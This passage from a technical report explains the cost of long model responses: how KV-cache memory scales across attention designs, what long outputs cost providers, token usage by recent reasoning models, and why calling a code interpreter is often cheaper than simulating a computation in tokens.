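Feng and colleagues also measured single responses of up to a million tokens. They prevented the model from ending its response, so the text reached exactly the length they wanted. The time for a response of T tokens closely followed

cT + dT²,

where c now stands for the fixed time per token, mainly for reading the weights, and the second term for reading a growing cache. For a version of Qwen2.5-7B on four of Nvidia's A800 GPUs, c was 5.7 milliseconds and d was 5.65 billionths of a second. The model therefore starts at about 175 tokens per second and slows to about 59 by the millionth token. The whole response takes a little over three hours.

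| Length of the response | Share of the time spent on the cache |
|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 0.5% |
| 131,000 tokens | 12% |
| 524,000 tokens | 34% |
| 1 million tokens | 50% |

On real hardware, the quadratic term becomes significant only for much longer responses than a count of operations suggests. Qwen2.5-72B has the same width and number of layers as the network in the example above, so attention takes half of its operations for a response of roughly 100,000 tokens. According to the fitted formula, however, the cache takes half the time on eight A800s only at 1.17 million tokens, far beyond the model's context window. In this model, eight query heads share each stored key and value, which reduces the cache to an eighth of its size without sharing. Sharing doesn't reduce the arithmetic, but the chip can do most of it in time it would otherwise spend waiting for memory.

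The software also makes a large difference. With a basic attention implementation on four A800s, the same model reached this point at 29,000 tokens, compared with more than a million with vLLM.

### The size of the cache

For each token, every attention layer stores a key and a value for each of its k key-value heads. With heads of length h and w bytes per number, the cache for c tokens takes

2 · L · k · h · w · c bytes.

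*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the size of the key-value cache for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of length 128, with each number stored in two bytes. Each token takes 327,680 bytes, so a text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB. A single user's text of a million tokens would take 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's weights take.

Kimi K3 needs much less, although it has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Only 24 of its 93 layers use attention, and the other 69 are recurrent. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, by the developers of another program for running models, gives the cache as about 27 KB per token for all 24 attention layers, or 27 GB for a million tokens on each GPU. The recurrent layers add a fixed 54 MB per request on each of eight GPUs, as much as the cache for 2,000 tokens.

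Kimi K3's attention layers also store one compressed vector per token, called a latent, instead of separate keys and values for every head. If all 93 layers used compressed attention, a million tokens would take about 105 GB of memory, compared with about 4.5 TB if they all used uncompressed attention. According to Erdil, compression quadruples the computation needed for attention in DeepSeek-V3, which uses the same technique. The extra computation is often worthwhile when the chip would otherwise be idle while data arrives from memory.

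Other recent models reduce the cache further. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights DeepSeek published in September 2026, needs 890 bytes of cache per token because several layers share one cache and the model stores most of its numbers in four bits. The table compares it with Kimi K3, Llama 3 70B and three models from *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). The last column multiplies the cache per token by a million, although some of these models can't attend to that many tokens.

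| Model | Layers with a growing cache | Cache per token | Fixed state per request | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | all 80 | 327,680 bytes | none | 328 GB |
| Qwen3 8B | all 36 | 147,456 bytes | none | 147 GB |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16 of 64 | 65,536 bytes | 148 MiB | 66 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | about 27 KB | 54 MB on each of eight GPUs | 27 GB |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 7 of 27 | 8,064 bytes | 42 MiB | 8 GB |
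| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | shared between layers | 890 bytes | a window of recent tokens | 0.9 GB |

In small hybrids, the growing KV cache soon takes up more memory than the fixed-size recurrent state. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) puts the crossover for Qwen3.5-4B at about 768 tokens. During a long chain of thought, the cache for the few attention layers therefore accounts for most of the memory a hybrid uses to store information about earlier tokens.

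### Full attention, sparse attention and recurrence

Sparse attention saves time by reading only part of the cache. Li and Wang's simulation of a Turing machine needs attention only at a few fixed distances, and they suggest a design in which each token attends to the tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places back. With a million tokens in the context, this takes 20 lookups per head instead of a million. They name LogSparse Transformers and PowerAttention as practical designs with similar patterns.

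This pattern reduces reading time but not storage. A token 300 places back is not needed now, but it will be in 212 steps, when it is 512 places back. The computer therefore has to keep the whole window, although it could move the parts it does not need yet to slower, cheaper memory.

| Design | Cached positions read per layer for the millionth token | Memory as the text grows |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1,000,000 | grows in every layer |
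| Attention at distances 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 20 per head | grows in every layer |
| Recurrent model | none, only a fixed state | constant |
| Hybrid model | 1,000,000, but only in the attention layers | grows only in the attention layers |

Merrill and colleagues give the memory per layer for models with the dimensions of Olmo 3 and a text of 32,000 tokens. Full attention with a separate key and value for each of 32 heads takes 512 MiB, and sharing them among groups of four heads reduces this to 128 MiB. Also limiting attention to the last 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 MiB. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid takes about 1 MiB at any length, but a model with only such layers cannot recall arbitrary details of a long text.

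Most sparse attention in current models chooses tokens by content rather than by distance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the company DeepSeek, describes a method that merges neighbouring cache entries and then attends only to the merged entries that seem most relevant, plus a short stretch of recent tokens. Other layers merge entries more heavily and attend to all of them. At a context of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs an estimated 27 per cent of the operations per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4*, V4's cache takes up about 2 per cent of the memory of an ordinary cache with eight key-value heads.

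*ZGCM-1* (2026) compares three designs with about 7.4 billion parameters each. At 256,000 tokens, a model with full attention in every layer needs 32 GiB of cache. A hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer needs 7 GiB. The third design needs 5 GiB because 27 of its 32 layers attend only to the last 128 tokens. Limiting most layers to recent tokens can therefore save memory, as recurrent layers do. The memory needed for a long text depends mostly on how many layers keep all of it.

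The recurrent layers that save memory in hybrids also make it harder to reuse computation when several requests begin with the same text. Requests can share a key-value cache because new tokens only add to it. A recurrent state changes with every token, so the software has to save copies at chosen points and reprocess any text after the last copy. For example, vLLM can save a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. This matters for agents, which repeatedly send the model nearly the same text.

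Measured speeds do not yet allow a clean comparison of the designs, because the models and hardware differ. Qwen2.5-72B, with full attention, starts at about 53 tokens per second on eight A800s. Kimi K3, a far larger hybrid, reaches 118 on 16 much newer GPUs. Time also grows faster than length in models that use full attention in only some of their layers. At 118,000 tokens, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took 1.37 times as long as Feng and colleagues would have predicted from short responses. It activates only about 5 billion parameters per token, so reading the weights takes little time, and the cache probably begins to affect speed at shorter lengths.

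### What long responses cost the provider

Most providers charge a fixed price per output token, but later tokens in a long response take more computing time. If a token sells for r dollars and the hardware costs κ dollars per second, a response that runs alone stops being profitable at

T = (r/κ − c)/d.

Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. If Qwen2.5-7B runs on four GPUs at that rate, a price of $20 per million tokens covers the cost up to about 584,000 tokens. Below about $12.70 per million, a response that runs alone loses money at any length.

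Batching normally makes such prices profitable, but long responses can keep running after the rest of the batch has finished. Feng and colleagues sent 1,000 requests at once to Qwen2.5-72B on eight GPUs, 11 of which required responses of about 128,000 tokens. The ordinary requests finished after 105 seconds, during which the machine produced about 3,700 tokens per second. The 11 long responses then took about three more hours, at only 130 tokens per second. At the same rent of $2 per GPU per hour, the hardware cost rises from about $1.20 per million tokens in the first period to $34 in the second.

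The test is somewhat artificial because no new requests arrived after the first thousand. A busy provider could fill the gaps with new requests, but the long responses would still take up memory, and in this test their caches alone were enough to fill it.

### How many tokens current models use

DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, used an average of 23,000 tokens per question on a competition mathematics exam. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 allow up to 128,000 output tokens per request, and Anthropic's batch service allows 300,000. The chain of thought counts towards these limits, and customers usually pay for it as output.

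Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, measured tokens and costs on a set of benchmarks that it combines into one score. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 points, each with its effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, at the highest level.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per task | 27,000 | 78,000 |
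| Cost per task | $3.26 | $7.63 |

GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The 27,000 output tokens therefore cost $1.35, less than half the cost of a task. Most of the rest is presumably input. An agent that uses tools sends its whole history back to the model at each turn, so total input also grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. If each of 60 turns adds 2,000 tokens, the agent resends about 3.5 million tokens of earlier text in total. Even with OpenAI's 90 per cent discount on cached text, those tokens would cost about $3.50.

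Artificial Analysis also reports that GPT-6 Astra outputs 54 tokens per second. At that rate, 27,000 tokens take more than eight minutes.

Open-weight models are usually cheaper. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists Kimi K3 at $15 per million output tokens. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed to a chart in which a July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $0.028 per task, while the models with higher scores cost between $0.40 and $3. The chart used an earlier version of the combined score, so its costs can't be compared directly with those in the table.

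The price per token can be a poor guide to the price per task. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about 60 per cent more per task, because it uses fewer tokens.

### When more tokens stop helping

A longer chain of thought can greatly improve results. In Greenblatt's tests, written reasoning doubled the share of mathematics problems that Claude Opus 4.5 solved. GPT-6 Astra's score also rises with each higher effort setting, as its cost goes from $0.82 to $3.26 per task.

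Tokens can partly replace parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, so Flash can write nearly four times as many tokens with the same amount of arithmetic, not counting attention. In DeepSeek's own tests, Flash with a larger token budget does about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks. It still does worse on the hardest agent tasks and on tests of knowledge, which makes sense for knowledge because extra computation cannot recover a fact that the weights do not contain.

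Li and Wang cite several studies in which longer chains of thought did not improve accuracy or even reduced it. The proofs give no reason to expect a benefit from extra tokens once the chain is long enough for the procedure the model follows, and each further step is another chance to make a mistake. Developers have tried to shorten chains by penalising length during training or by training on examples of varying length.

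Newer models often do better with fewer tokens. On programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 62 with a third of the tokens that GPT-5.6 Sol used to score 55. On ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4 per cent, up from 30.3, with "substantially fewer output tokens". These comparisons show that the length of a chain is a poor measure of how much useful work it contains, but they don't show that Sol would have improved by writing less, because they are between different models.

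Models can also stop too early. On a benchmark of office work, Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, and Astra's rating was about 45 points lower. The shorter runs could plausibly explain the lower rating, but Artificial Analysis did not test this.

### Writing a program instead

A model that can run code often doesn't need to write out a long computation in tokens. Sorting 1,000 items by simulating a program takes about 140,000 tokens by the earlier estimate, which sets all constants to one. This is more than GPT-6.2 Astra can write in one response. The table uses GPT-6 Astra's price and speed and leaves out the cost of input.

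| Method | Output tokens | Price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the program, with constants set to one | 140,000 | $7.00 | 43 minutes |
| Simulate the program, with ten instructions per comparison | 7.5 million | $375 | 39 hours |
| Write out the sorted list directly, at three tokens per item | 3,000 | $0.15 | 56 seconds |
| Call an interpreter with a short program | about 50 | $0.0025 | 1 second |

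The interpreter sorts the list in less than a thousandth of a second. If the items are in a file, the model does not have to read them. If they have to appear in its response, copying them out adds about 3,000 tokens.

Kimi K3 would simulate the program more cheaply and quickly than GPT-6 Astra, generating 140,000 tokens for $2.10 in a little over six minutes with speculative decoding. Its weights alone require about 208 billion operations per token, or almost three trillion per program step at 14 tokens per step. An ordinary processor carries out the same step in about a billionth of a second.

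The third row is a fairer comparison with the interpreter than the first two. A transformer can use attention to find the next item in order instead of imitating a sorting program. This takes far fewer tokens, but one skipped or repeated item makes the list wrong, and the method does not guarantee that a trained model gets every lookup right.

The gap is similar for the Tower of Hanoi. At GPT-6 Astra's price, generating a program like those Lawsen's models wrote for 15 disks would cost at most $0.25, while listing every move would cost about $16.

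Calling an interpreter also costs money, because in many systems the result goes back to the model in a new request together with the earlier text. If that text is 100,000 cached tokens, resending it costs $0.10 at GPT-6 Astra's discounted rate, as much as 2,000 output tokens. Reasoning in tokens is cheaper for a sum that takes 50 tokens to work out, while running a program is usually cheaper for a computation of a few thousand steps.

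The model still needs tokens to understand the problem, choose an algorithm, write the program and find its mistakes. It also needs them for steps that no one can write an exact rule for, such as deciding which of two customer complaints is more serious. Even then, a program can handle the steps that do have exact rules. Ranking 1,000 complaints by comparing pairs takes about 10,000 judgements, which at 200 tokens each would cost $100 with GPT-6 Astra. If the model instead scores each complaint and a program sorts the scores, the output costs $10, although separate scores may be less consistent than direct comparisons.
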